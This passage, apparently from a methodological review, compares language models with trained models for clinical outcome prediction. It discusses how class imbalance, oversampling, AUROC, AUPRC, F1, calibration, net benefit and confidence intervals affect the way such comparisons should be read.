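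The high AUROCs for return to hospital may come partly from how the outcome was defined. Zhu and colleagues counted death within 30 days of discharge as a return, and their counts give every patient a label, including the 17 who died in hospital. If those 17 are among the 53 positives, a system could identify almost a third of the positives by recognizing a fatal stay. This would help explain why the LSTM, a neural network for sequences, reached 0.825 on structured records, while the best trained model in REACT-LLM reached 0.733 on a similar task. Clinicians gave the explanations for return to hospital from discharge summaries an average of 2.8 out of 5 for accuracy and safety, the lowest marks in the study.

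The structured records also cover the whole stay, and the prediction is made at discharge. The AUROC of 0.943 therefore does not show how well AdaCare, a neural network for hospital records, would predict a death days in advance.

Zhu and colleagues' review of errors gives an idea of sensitivity and specificity, which they do not report. They report drawing 100 test cases at random, 25 for each combination of outcome and data type, and having five clinicians assess the leading language model's answers. The sample had 15 true positives, 24 true negatives, 60 false positives and 1 false negative. These counts give a sensitivity of 94%, a specificity of 29% and an accuracy of 39%. A rule that flags nobody would have an accuracy of 84%. The sample mixes four tasks, and the researchers do not state the threshold. Still, the models with the best AUROCs apparently flagged three quarters of the patients,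 and a hospital would have to choose a new threshold before using them.

The sample contained only one missed case, which weakens Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that flawed clinical reasoning is typical of missed cases.

The researchers ran the language models in April and September 2025, and the newest, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, came out that August. The models in REACT-LLM date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and Brown and colleagues tested even older ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released several stronger generations, so these studies do not show whether trained models still lead on structured records. But newer models are not always better at this task. In predicting death from structured records, GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.813, while the older GPT-4o had 0.860 with example patients in its prompt and 0.762 without them.

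### A COVID-19 comparison based on F1

Comparisons that use F1 are harder to apply to another hospital. In *Large language models versus classical machine learning performance in COVID-19 mortality prediction* (*Scientific Reports*, November 2025), Ghaffarzadeh-Esfahani and colleagues predicted deaths from COVID-19 using records of 9,134 patients from four hospitals. The best trained models, XGBoost and a random forest, reached an F1 of 0.87 in internal tests and 0.83 in external ones. GPT-4, the best language model without further training, reached 0.43.

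A rule that predicts death for every patient has an F1 of 2π / (1 + π), where π is the proportion of patients who die. Such a rule would match GPT-4's 0.43 if 27% of the tested patients died, and it would reach 0.67 if the test set were rebalanced so that half died. Rebalancing would also raise the scores of good models. A model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% has an F1 of 0.71 when 10% of patients die and 0.86 when half do. The F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.43 therefore apply only at the death rate of the patients tested.

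F1 also depends on both how well a model ranks patients and which threshold is chosen. Mistral-7B, a small open language model, initially identified only 1% of the deaths. After the researchers trained it on labelled patients, it identified 79% and had an F1 of 0.74. The training may have improved the model's ability to recognize patients at risk, or mainly made it predict death more often, and F1 cannot distinguish between the two. A model can also rank patients fairly well and still have a low F1. In *ClinicalBench* (2024), an earlier comparison in which trained models also led, XGBoost predicted return to hospital with an AUROC of about 0.69 but an F1 of only about 0.20.

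### When only a few dozen patients are available

In all these studies, the leading trained models for structured data learned from thousands of patients. With much less data, a language model's general medical knowledge can matter more. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* (Bigan and Dufour, 2026) tested this with training sets of 10, 20 and 50 patients. Both researchers work at the company TinyPred.

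The researchers used three datasets with very different prevalences. Of 1,205 patients with sepsis, 15.9% died within 30 days. Of 462 patients with stomach cancer, 55.8% had cancer in the lymph nodes. Of 584 patients with either acute myeloid leukemia or the related acute promyelocytic leukemia, 12.3% had the promyelocytic type. Other researchers published all three datasets after the language models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the answers.

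For each dataset, Bigan and Dufour drew nine separate training sets of each size and tested every model on 400 other patients. Llama 3.3 70B and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o received the training patients as examples in the prompt. The trained models were logistic regression, a random forest, LightGBM, TabPFN and TabICL. The last two are neural networks for tabular data that other researchers had pretrained on artificial datasets.

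With 10 training patients, the language models had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.94, about the same as the trained models with 50. The language models' lead over every trained model was statistically significant at 10 and 20 patients for sepsis and stomach cancer, but only at 10 for leukemia. F1, average precision and balanced accuracy mostly showed the same pattern. Since the result holds for several measures and for prevalences from 12% to 56%, class balance is unlikely to explain it.

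The language models did better because they could use the meaning of the data. Ten patients from the leukemia dataset include only one with the rarer type, and a trained model can learn little from one case. A language model may already have learned how the two types affect clotting and blood counts. When the researchers replaced the names of the measurements with codes, rescaled the values and labelled the outcomes 0 and 1, the language models did no better than the trained models.

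Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern when predicting deaths in MIMIC-IV. AdaCare's AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.800 when they trained it on only five patients who died and five who survived, which was below GPT-4o's 0.860. But on their COVID-19 data, a trained model called CatBoost reached 0.994 with ten patients, so a language model could hardly have done better. Trained models need fewer patients to catch up with language models when the measurements separate the two groups more clearly.

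A language model can also supply medical knowledge without making the predictions. In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a short computer program of if-then rules or point scores, using statistics from the training data and medical cut-offs that the model suggested. The model then revised the program over several rounds, each time after receiving a list of errors. The finished program classifies patients without the language model.

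They tested the method on a private critical-care database, CCID, and on predicting depression from blood measurements in UK Biobank. Half of the patients in each test set were positive. On CCID, the rules were 64% accurate after training on 10 patients, compared with 58% for the best trained model. With 50 patients, a trained model was 72% accurate and the rules 68%. With 1,000, XGBoost was 77% accurate and the rules 71%.

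For depression, the ranking of methods depends on the measure. With 10 training patients, the rules had the highest F1 (0.623) of any method that did not give every patient the same answer, but their accuracy was 53%, compared with 56% for logistic regression. The rules flagged 78% of patients with depression and 72% of those without it, and frequent flagging raises F1 when half the patients are positive.

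### Training on unbalanced data

Class balance in the training data also matters. Xu and colleagues varied the ratio of positive to negative patients in the training data from 50:1 to 1:50 and kept the test data balanced. They classified patients with each trained model at a threshold of 0.5 and did not give either class extra weight. The table shows results on CCID with 1,000 training patients. The percentages were calculated from the published counts and differ slightly from the published rates for the written rules at 1:1.

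| Positive to negative in training | XGBoost, sensitivity | XGBoost, specificity | XGBoost, accuracy | Written rules, sensitivity | Written rules, specificity | Written rules, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:1 | 99.9% | 0.8% | 50.3% | 78.7% | 43.2% | 60.9% |
| 10:1 | 96.6% | 26.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% | 45.6% | 61.8% |
| 2:1 | 82.4% | 67.8% | 75.1% | 79.2% | 55.1% | 67.1% |
| 1:1 | 75.9% | 76.3% | 76.1% | 75.0% | 66.7% | 70.9% |
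| 1:2 | 60.3% | 88.9% | 74.6% | 83.3% | 49.6% | 66.4% |
| 1:10 | 18.2% | 98.2% | 58.2% | 79.8% | 58.2% | 69.0% |
| 1:50 | 1.5% | 100% | 50.8% | 76.0% | 58.9% | 67.5% |

At a class ratio of 50:1, XGBoost flagged nearly everyone, and at 1:50 it flagged 23 of 3,000 people. Most of the other trained models behaved similarly. Xu and colleagues conclude that their written rules work better under severe imbalance.

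The trained models collapse mainly because the threshold stays at 0.5. Suppose that a patient's measurements are L times as common among positive patients as among negative ones, and that the training data have k positive patients for each negative one. The odds that such a patient is positive in the training data are then:

odds = k × L

A score above 0.5 means odds above 1, so the model flags the patient only if L is larger than 1/k. At a training ratio of 1:50, the patient's measurements must be more than 50 times as common among positive patients as among negative ones. Few patients have measurements that distinctive, so the model flags almost nobody. At 50:1, the measurements need only be more than 1/50 as common, so it flags nearly everyone.

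On a balanced test set, the most accurate rule is to predict positive for every patient whose likelihood ratio L is above 1. For a model trained with k positive patients per negative patient, this means a threshold of k / (1 + k), which is the share of positive patients in the training data. At a ratio of 1:50, the threshold is about 2%. A patient with a score of 10% has odds of 0.11 in the training data. The odds in the balanced test data are 50 times higher, about 5.6, which is a probability of about 85%. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would still predict that this patient is negative.

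Imbalance also leaves a model with fewer positive patients to learn from, because 1,000 patients at a ratio of 1:50 include only about 20. But XGBoost was 67% accurate on the same task after training on 50 patients, half of them positive. It would probably have done much better than 50.8% if the researchers had discarded most of the negative patients. They do not report AUROC, which would show how much of its ability to rank patients XGBoost had lost.

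The written rules had two advantages that have little to do with learning from rare cases. Xu and colleagues selected the final version of the rules using a balanced validation set of 1,000 patients, so the selection reflected the class balance of the test set. They could have used the same patients to choose a threshold for XGBoost. When they prompted the language model to revise the rules, they also instructed it to avoid rules that gave almost everyone the same answer.

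Even so, the rules failed on some of the depression data. With 3,000 training patients at a ratio of 1:50, they flagged 98% of patients with depression and 97% of those without. Trained models under the same conditions had the opposite problem and flagged almost nobody.

The choice of language model also affected how many patients the rules flagged. For depression, with balanced training data, rules written by GPT-5.5 had a sensitivity of 89.9% and a specificity of 19.2%, while those written by Gemini 3.1 Pro had 71.5% and 49.7%. GPT-5.5's rules had the highest F1 of the seven versions, 0.664, but the lowest accuracy, 54.5%. Flagging every patient would have given an F1 of 0.667.

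### Oversampling and its effect on risk scores

Researchers often rebalance the training data to prevent this kind of collapse. They can drop some negative patients, repeat positive ones, or give positive patients more weight. A popular method, SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique), creates artificial positive patients by placing each one at a random point between a real positive patient and a similar positive patient.

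Any of these methods changes k and therefore the scores. If 5% of patients have the outcome, there are 19 negatives for each positive, and balancing the classes multiplies the odds by about 19. The table shows how this affects the scores of an otherwise accurate model.

| Actual risk | Score after balancing the classes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 20% | 83% |

After rebalancing, a threshold of 50% flags everyone whose actual risk is above 5%. The researchers could have made the same predictions without rebalancing by lowering the threshold to 5%, and the scores could still have been read as risks. A doctor who takes a score of 68% as the risk for a patient whose actual risk is 10% may recommend unnecessary treatment.

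*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) tested these corrections with logistic regression, using simulations and data on the diagnosis of ovarian cancer. Dropping negatives, repeating positives and SMOTE all made the predicted risks much too high, and none improved AUROC. The methods brought sensitivity and specificity closer together, but changing the threshold had a similar effect.

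Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) extended the simulations to other kinds of trained model in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. In every scenario, models trained without a correction were at least as well calibrated as models trained with one. Adjusting the scores afterwards did not always fix the miscalibration. SMOTE changes more than the odds, because the artificial patients it creates may not resemble real ones, so dividing the odds by 19 may not recover the actual risks.

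Oversampling before setting aside the test patients also distorts the test results. Some artificial patients in the test set will closely resemble real patients in the training set, and the test set will have an unrealistic prevalence. Researchers can avoid both problems by splitting the data first and oversampling only the training part.

Weighting also affects Bigan and Dufour's comparison of language models with trained ones. They gave the rarer class more weight when they trained logistic regression, the random forest and LightGBM, which does little harm to AUROC but distorts the predicted risks. They calibrated the language models' probabilities, which had mostly been close to 0 or 1, but left the trained models' scores uncalibrated. The language models had a higher net benefit, which depends on accurate risks. Bigan and Dufour acknowledge that calibration might have improved the trained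 models' net benefit too.

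## Other summary scores, and counting the cost of each error

Researchers can replace accuracy with several other scores calculated from the same four counts. These scores often rank the same two models differently because each weights missed cases and false alarms differently, and the weights are usually implicit. The table gives eight scores for model A (sensitivity 60%, specificity 95%) and model B (sensitivity 90%, specificity 70%). The last two rows assume that a clinician would treat any patient whose risk is at least 10% and at least 20%, respectively.

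| | A, prevalence 10% | B, prevalence 10% | A, prevalence 50% | B, prevalence 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.5% | 72.0% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 77.5% | 80.0% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| F1 | 0.585 | 0.391 | 0.727 | 0.818 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.538 | 0.375 | 0.587 | 0.612 |
| Positive predictive value | 57.1% | 25.0% | 92.3% | 75.0% |
| Negative predictive value | 95.5% | 98.4% | 70.4% | 87.5% |
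| Net benefit, treating at 10% risk | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.297 | 0.433 |
| Net benefit, treating at 20% risk | 0.049 | 0.023 | 0.294 | 0.413 |

At a prevalence of 10%, A does better on five of the eight scores and B on three. At 50%, B does better on every score except positive predictive value. The next table gives the formula for each score, how the score changes when prevalence rises but sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and the scores of the two constant rules. N is the number of patients and t is the lowest risk at which the clinician would treat.

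| | Formula | As prevalence rises | Always-negative rule | Always-positive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | Stays the same | 50% | 50% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Rises | 0 | 2π / (1 + π) |
| Matthews correlation | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) | Rises, then falls | 0 by convention | 0 by convention |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | Rises | Undefined | π |
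| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | Falls | 1 − π | Undefined |
| Net benefit | TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t) | Rises | 0 | π − (1 − π) × t/(1 − t) |

### The weights inside balanced accuracy, F1 and Matthews correlation

Balanced accuracy is what accuracy would be if half the patients had the outcome. It does not change with prevalence, but it has the same hidden weighting of errors as the Youden index, because it equals (Youden index + 1)/2. At a prevalence of 10%, a missed case counts as much as nine false alarms.

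In balanced accuracy, a missed case in Düsseldorf counted less than a third as much as a false alarm, because three quarters of the children there had appendicitis. The hybrid therefore ranked below GPT-5.5 on this score, although it missed far fewer cases.

F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. It equals twice the number of correctly flagged patients, divided by the number of positive patients plus the number of flagged patients. Flagging one more patient, whose risk is p, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. Researchers who tune a model for the highest F1 therefore end up with a risk threshold of half that F1, for example 29% if the best F1 is 0.585. This threshold is higher for better models, however harmful a missed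 case is.

F1 also depends on which outcome researchers call positive. At a prevalence of 50%, B has a higher F1 than A, at 0.818 compared with 0.727. If survival were the positive outcome instead of death, the same predictions would give A the higher F1, at 0.809 compared with 0.778.

The F1 formula leaves out true negatives. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) considers F1 well suited to rare positives for this reason. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, regard this omission as a flaw in medicine, where one aim is to spare healthy patients unnecessary treatment.

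The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between predictions and outcomes, both coded as 0 or 1. A perfect model scores 1, and a model whose answers are unrelated to the outcome scores 0. For a model that does better than chance, it equals the square root of (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (positive predictive value + negative predictive value − 1), so a high score requires all four rates to be fairly high. It uses true negatives, and swapping the positive and negative labels does not change it. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics* warns that it can be unstable when positives are extremely rare. It also does not account for how serious each type of error is.

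As prevalence rises, B overtakes A at 31% on F1, 44% on Matthews correlation and 45% on accuracy. Van Calster and colleagues compared such scores across thousands of combinations of prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. When half the patients were positive, accuracy ranked the combinations almost exactly as balanced accuracy and Matthews correlation did. Across all prevalences, the rankings agreed less closely, so the choice of score matters most when the classes are unbalanced.

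### Precision-recall curves and rare outcomes

A precision-recall curve plots positive predictive value (precision) against sensitivity (recall) at every threshold. Random scores give a flat line where precision equals the prevalence. The area under the curve is called AUPRC, and average precision is the usual way to estimate it.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argued in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that ROC curves can mislead readers when positives are rare. In one of their simulations, a classifier found 500 of 1,000 positives and raised 160 false alarms among 1,000 negatives. With 10,000 negatives, it raised 1,600 false alarms. The ROC curve was the same in both cases, but precision fell from about 75% to about 25%.

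They also compared programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, short regulatory molecules, on a test set with 111 positives among 13,555 candidates. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUROC of 0.772 and an AUPRC of 0.106, because more of its highest-scoring candidates were real.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reply in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* that the ROC curve does not hide precision, because anyone who knows the class balance can calculate it from a point on the curve using the formula for positive predictive value.

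In one set of simulations, AUROC stayed constant when the share of positives went from 50% to 1%, while AUPRC for the same classifier fell sharply. Subtracting the prevalence from AUPRC, or dividing AUPRC by it, did not correct for this, because how much AUPRC falls depends on the classifier.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how the two areas differ. Both can be calculated by taking each positive patient's score in turn as the threshold and finding the share of negatives flagged. AUROC is 1 minus the average of these shares. AUPRC divides each share by the share of all patients flagged at that threshold, then multiplies the average by 1 − π before subtracting it from 1. Few patients are flagged at high thresholds, so this division makes errors among the highest scores lower AUPRC the most.

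The ten patients from the threshold example illustrate this. Ranked from highest score to lowest, the first, second, fourth and seventh patients died and the other six survived.

| | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Third and fourth patients swapped | 0.875 | 0.893 |
| Sixth and seventh patients swapped | 0.875 | 0.854 |

Each swap puts one death above one survivor and raises AUROC by the same amount, but average precision rises by 0.063 for the swap near the top and by 0.024 for the one further down.

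McDermott and colleagues conclude that class imbalance is not a good reason to choose AUPRC. They recommend it when false alarms are much worse than misses, as in choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests. They recommend AUROC when a missed case is the worse error, as in cancer screening, because the threshold will be low and the errors that matter are among the lower scores.

They also found that AUPRC can favor groups of patients in which the outcome is more common. In simulations with one group at 5% prevalence and another at 1%, repeatedly choosing the change that most improved AUPRC mainly helped the 5% group. In the more realistic version, ranking within the 1% group got worse. The effect was mild and mixed on four real datasets, where the groups' prevalences were closer together.

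McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that claim AUPRC is better for rare outcomes, 167 of them without a citation. *BiPETE* (2025), a model that predicts alcohol and substance use disorders from health records, uses AUPRC on the grounds that the outcome is rare and missing a case has serious consequences. McDermott and colleagues advise against AUPRC in that situation. *VAE-Inf* (2026) also prefers AUPRC for rare outcomes and cites Saito and Rehmsmeier in support.

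Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that readers can overlook a large number of false alarms in an ROC curve. Reporting precision at the thresholds a hospital might use fixes this. AUPRC, like AUROC, averages over all thresholds, so it does not give the number of false alarms.

### Calibration, and why a yes or no cannot be checked for it

A model is well calibrated if about 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome, and the same holds for other risks. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish several levels of calibration and illustrate them with ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. They used the records of 894 women, 434 (49%) of whom had a malignant tumor.

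The simplest check compares the number of cases with the sum of the predicted risks. The women had 23% more malignant tumors than ADNEX predicted, so its risks were too low on average. The calibration slope is below 1 if the risks are too extreme and above 1 if they are too close together. ADNEX's slope was 0.93, which is about right. A calibration plot shows the observed frequency at each level of predicted risk. The average gap between observed frequency and predicted risk summarizes the plot, but does not show whether the risks were too high or too low. For the appendicitis hybrid in Regensburg, the average gap was 17 percentage points.

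AUROC cannot detect any of these problems, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

A system that answers only yes or no cannot be checked for calibration, because it gives no risk to compare with the observed frequency. Flagging more patients than have the outcome does not show that it overestimates risk. At a prevalence of 10%, B flags 360 patients in 1,000 when only 100 have the outcome, but a doctor who would treat anyone with a risk above 5% might want to flag that many. Treating yes as a risk of 100% and no as a risk of 0% does not help, because the Brier score is then the share of patients misclassified and any mistake makes the system look overconfident.

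Researchers can afterwards calculate the average risk among patients who received each answer, but this only gives the predictive values, which change with prevalence. When A answers yes, the average risk is 57% at a prevalence of 10% and 92% at a prevalence of 50%.

### Deriving net benefit from a threshold

Net benefit starts from the lowest risk at which a clinician would treat, which *Decision curve analysis* calls the threshold probability. It follows from the costs of the two errors, as in the prompts that stated a cost ratio for emergency cases. If treating a patient who has the outcome brings a gain G, and treating one who does not brings a harm H, then t × G = (1 − t) × H at the threshold t, so:

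H / G = t / (1 − t)

A clinician who treats only when the risk is at least 10% considers an unnecessary treatment one ninth as bad as a missed one. If the threshold is 20%, it is one quarter as bad.

Treating everyone a model flags brings a total gain of TP × G and a total harm of FP × H. Dividing by G and by the number of patients gives:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

In terms of sensitivity and specificity, net benefit is π × sensitivity − (1 − π) × (1 − specificity) × t/(1 − t), the form used in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. A net benefit of 0.055 is equivalent to finding 55 positive patients in every 1,000 with no false alarms. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* credits the underlying idea to Peirce, who also proposed the measure for Finley's tornado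 forecasts.

Accuracy and balanced accuracy are special cases of net benefit. When t is 50%, net benefit equals accuracy minus (1 − π). When t equals the prevalence, net benefit equals π × (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Each score therefore ranks models correctly for a clinician with the corresponding threshold.

Per 1,000 patients at a prevalence of 10%, B finds 30 more cases than A and raises 225 more false alarms. The two have equal net benefit when 30 = 225 × t/(1 − t), which gives t = 11.8%.

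| Lowest risk at which the clinician would treat | A | B | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.058 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.000 |
| 11.8% | 0.054 | 0.054 | −0.020 |
| 20% | 0.049 | 0.023 | −0.125 |
| 30% | 0.041 | −0.026 | −0.286 |

B is the better choice for a clinician who would treat at a risk of 10%, and A is better for one who would wait until 20%. At a threshold of 30%, B is worse than treating nobody, because only 25% of the patients it flags have the outcome.

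In general, treating the patients a model flags is better than treating nobody if the model's positive predictive value is above the threshold, and better than treating everybody if the risk among unflagged patients is below the threshold. The table gives the best choice for each range of thresholds.

| Prevalence | Treat everyone | Use B | Use A | Treat nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Below 1.6% | 1.6% to 11.8% | 11.8% to 57.1% | Above 57.1% |
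| 50% | Below 12.5% | 12.5% to 54.5% | 54.5% to 92.3% | Above 92.3% |

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. A system that gives only a yes or no flags the same patients at every threshold, as here. For a model that gives risks, the threshold also determines which patients are flagged, so an accurate model can suit both cautious and less cautious clinicians, but only if its risks are well calibrated.

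*Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* gives an example of choosing thresholds for a rare outcome. The researchers calibrated their model, then calculated its net benefit at thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. These are above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5% and below the risk at which doing nothing would be unreasonable. Without a model, every patient's estimated risk is the bleeding rate, so a doctor with a threshold below that rate would already treat everyone.

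### Net benefit in two published comparisons

In the study of bleeding in the brain, zero-shot GPT correctly predicted 33 more deaths than XGBoost at a cut-off of 0.5, but raised 137 more false alarms. GPT is therefore more useful to a doctor who would act at a risk below about 19%, and XGBoost is more useful at higher thresholds. When XGBoost's cut-off is lowered to 0.16, it is better than GPT at 0.5 for any threshold above about 11%. For a doctor who would act at 10%, GPT should be compared with XGBoost at a cut-off of 0.10, provided XGBoost's risks are well calibrated, but Kuo and colleagues do not report results for that cut-off.

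Whether the hybrid is the best choice in the Düsseldorf appendicitis comparison depends on what happens after a yes. It found 63 more cases than GPT-5.5 and raised 33 more false alarms, so it has the higher net benefit unless the surgeon's threshold is above about 66%. Below about 35%, treating every child as having appendicitis is better than using the hybrid. The threshold is probably low if a yes leads to a night of observation, in which case the hybrid adds nothing. It is higher if a yes leads to an operation, and the hybrid could then be the best choice or could do worse than GPT-5.5.

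### What the STRATOS guidance recommends

Van Calster and colleagues wrote their paper for the STRATOS initiative, an international group of statisticians that publishes guidance on methods for medical research. A version appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). They assessed 32 measures for models that predict the probability of a yes/no outcome, using two criteria.

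The first criterion is whether a measure is proper, meaning that no model can be expected to score better on it than a model that gives the correct probabilities. The second is whether it clearly measures either statistical performance or the value of decisions. Measures of decision value must also properly include error costs. Seventeen measures met both criteria, 14 met one, and only F1 met neither.

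They tested the first criterion on 2,000 simulated datasets in which about 30% of patients had the outcome and the treatment threshold was 10%. One model gave every patient the correct risk. Another pushed risks below 50% toward 0 and the rest toward 1, so it flagged only patients whose actual risk was at least 50%.

| | Correct risks | Distorted risks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41% | 74% |
| Balanced accuracy | 57% | 62% |
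| Matthews correlation | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| AUROC | 0.746 | 0.746 |
| Net benefit | 0.231 | 0.096 |

The correct model flagged most patients, as it should if a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The first three scores do not use that ratio, so the distorted model did better on them.

The same happened with real patients when Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's underestimated risks. At a threshold of 10%, sensitivity rose from 95% to 98% and specificity fell from 64% to 42%. Accuracy fell from 79% to 69% and F1 from 0.82 to 0.76, while net benefit rose only from 0.443 to 0.444. The correction brought almost no clinical gain at this threshold, but anyone judging it by accuracy or F1 would have seen a serious setback.

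Van Calster and colleagues consider four items essential to report:

- AUROC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted risks, separately for patients with and without the outcome

They advise against accuracy, balanced accuracy, the Youden index, F1 and Matthews correlation, because a wrong model can score higher than the correct one on these measures at the thresholds clinicians use. They also advise against AUPRC, because it combines how well a model ranks patients with an unstated assumption about how much each kind of error matters. McDermott and colleagues still accept AUPRC for some uses. Researchers may report sensitivity with specificity, or both the positive and negative predictive values, as descriptive measures.

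The threshold that maximizes F1 equals half the best F1 and can be far from the prevalence. This casts doubt on the claim in Van Calster and colleagues' guidance that F1 cannot favor a wrong model if the threshold equals the prevalence. In their simulation, the threshold that maximized F1 was about 0.28, close to the prevalence of 0.30.

The guidance is hard to apply to many language models because they answer only yes or no. Researchers cannot draw a calibration plot or a plot of risks from such answers, and the ROC graph has only one point. Of the four essential items, they can fully report only net benefit.

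### Manski's case against sensitivity and specificity

The economist Charles Manski goes further than the STRATOS group, writing in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) that "sensitivity and specificity do not inform clinical decisions". A clinician has the test result and wants to know whether the patient is ill, but sensitivity is the probability of a positive result in a patient already known to be ill. Manski quotes Altman and Bland, who made the same point in 1994 when they recommended predictive values for diagnosis.

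In Manski's model of treatment choice, a clinician who knows how good or bad each combination of treatment and illness is for a patient should treat when the probability of illness is above a threshold. If treatment makes the illness milder without preventing it, the threshold is H / (H + G), the same as in net benefit. The decision therefore depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. Manski argues that the average squared error is a poor guide to patient care, because large errors in a predicted risk do no harm if they leave it on the correct side. He also knows of no coherent way to use the ROC curve to inform clinical decisions.

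He thinks researchers keep using sensitivity and specificity partly because they are easier to measure. Estimating predictive values requires a representative sample of patients whose true condition is known. Researchers often know patients' true condition only in special groups, so they measure sensitivity and specificity in those groups and assume that the two rates hold elsewhere. They could then calculate the predictive values from these rates and the prevalence, but the prevalence is often uncertain.

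Manski's criticism is largely right, since a sensitivity of 90% gives a doctor no reason to treat or not to treat a particular patient. But his account also contains the main defense of sensitivity and specificity. Together with the prevalence and the threshold, they determine the net benefit, so they are enough to choose between two systems. By contrast, a predictive value measured on a balanced test set does not carry over to an ordinary ward.

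A doctor can also use the two rates to update an individual patient's risk. A yes from model A multiplies the odds of the outcome by 0.60 / 0.05 = 12, and a yes from B multiplies them by 0.90 / 0.30 = 3. If the patient's risk was 30% beforehand, a yes from A raises it to about 84%, and a yes from B raises it to about 56%. This assumes that the two rates apply to patients like this one and that the model did not use the same information as the doctor's first estimate. The second assumption is doubtful for a language model that has read the patient's whole record.

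When the prevalence is uncertain, Manski proposes calculating a range of predictive values. Suppose a hospital knows only that between 5% and 15% of its patients have the outcome, and its doctors would treat any patient with a risk of at least 20%. If A answers yes, the patient's risk is between 39% and 68%, and if A answers no, it is between 2% and 7%, so the doctors can act on either answer without knowing the prevalence more precisely. If B answers yes, the risk is between 14% and 35%. The doctors should treat the patients B flags only if the prevalence is above 7.7%, so they would have to measure it first.

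## Sampling error, unusable answers and what a report should state

Researchers estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of patients, so both rates have a margin of error. If Zhuang and colleagues had enrolled a different 266 people with lung cancer, their hybrid would have caught a somewhat different share of the pain episodes. Language models add further uncertainty because they may answer differently on a second run or give no usable answer, and because their training data may include the test records.

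### Precision depends on the number of positive patients

Sensitivity is a share of the positive patients, so adding negative patients does not make it more precise. If a model's true sensitivity is Se and researchers test it on P positive patients, the measured value typically differs from the true one by about:

standard error = √(Se × (1 − Se) / P)

Halving this error takes four times as many positive patients. The same formula gives the error in specificity, with the number of negative patients in place of P.

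The head-injury test set from Taiwan had far more patients than the brain-haemorrhage study (5,475 compared with 435) but slightly fewer deaths (80 compared with 86), so its sensitivities are no more precise. Its specificities are much more precise, with a margin of error of less than one percentage point either way.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of studies. The simplest version is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which works badly with few patients. For a model that catches 10 of 10 cases, it runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, avoids this problem and gives 72% to 100%. For a measured share p of n patients, with z = 1.96:

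center = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

At 72 hours, the pain hybrid detected 23 of 28 episodes, so p is 0.821 and n is 28. The interval has a center of 0.783 and a half-width of 0.139, so it runs from 64% to 92%.

| | Pain episodes caught | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, 48 hours | 39 of 47 | 83.0% | 70% to 91% |
| Hybrid, 48 hours | 44 of 47 | 93.6% | 83% to 98% |
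| Trained model, 72 hours | 20 of 28 | 71.4% | 53% to 85% |
| Hybrid, 72 hours | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64% to 92% |
| Hybrid, 48 hours, later patients | 28 of 40 | 70.0% | 55% to 82% |

The interval for the hybrid's specificity at 72 hours is much narrower, from 89% to 95%, because 238 patients had no pain. At 48 hours, the hybrid's sensitivity intervals for the first group and the later patients do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

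These intervals assume that each patient is an independent test. The 64 emergencies in the ChatGPT Health test were versions of only two scenarios. The Wilson interval for 31 of 64 is 37% to 60%. But the tool did far worse on one scenario than on the other, so its sensitivity on a third could be far outside that range. Hospital data have a milder form of the same problem when one patient contributes several admissions.

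### Testing two models on the same patients

The intervals for the hybrid and the trained model overlap at both times, but checking for overlap is not a proper comparison because both models scored the same patients. McNemar's test (1947) accounts for this pairing by using only the patients on whom the models disagree, since patients whom both catch or both miss do not help distinguish the models.

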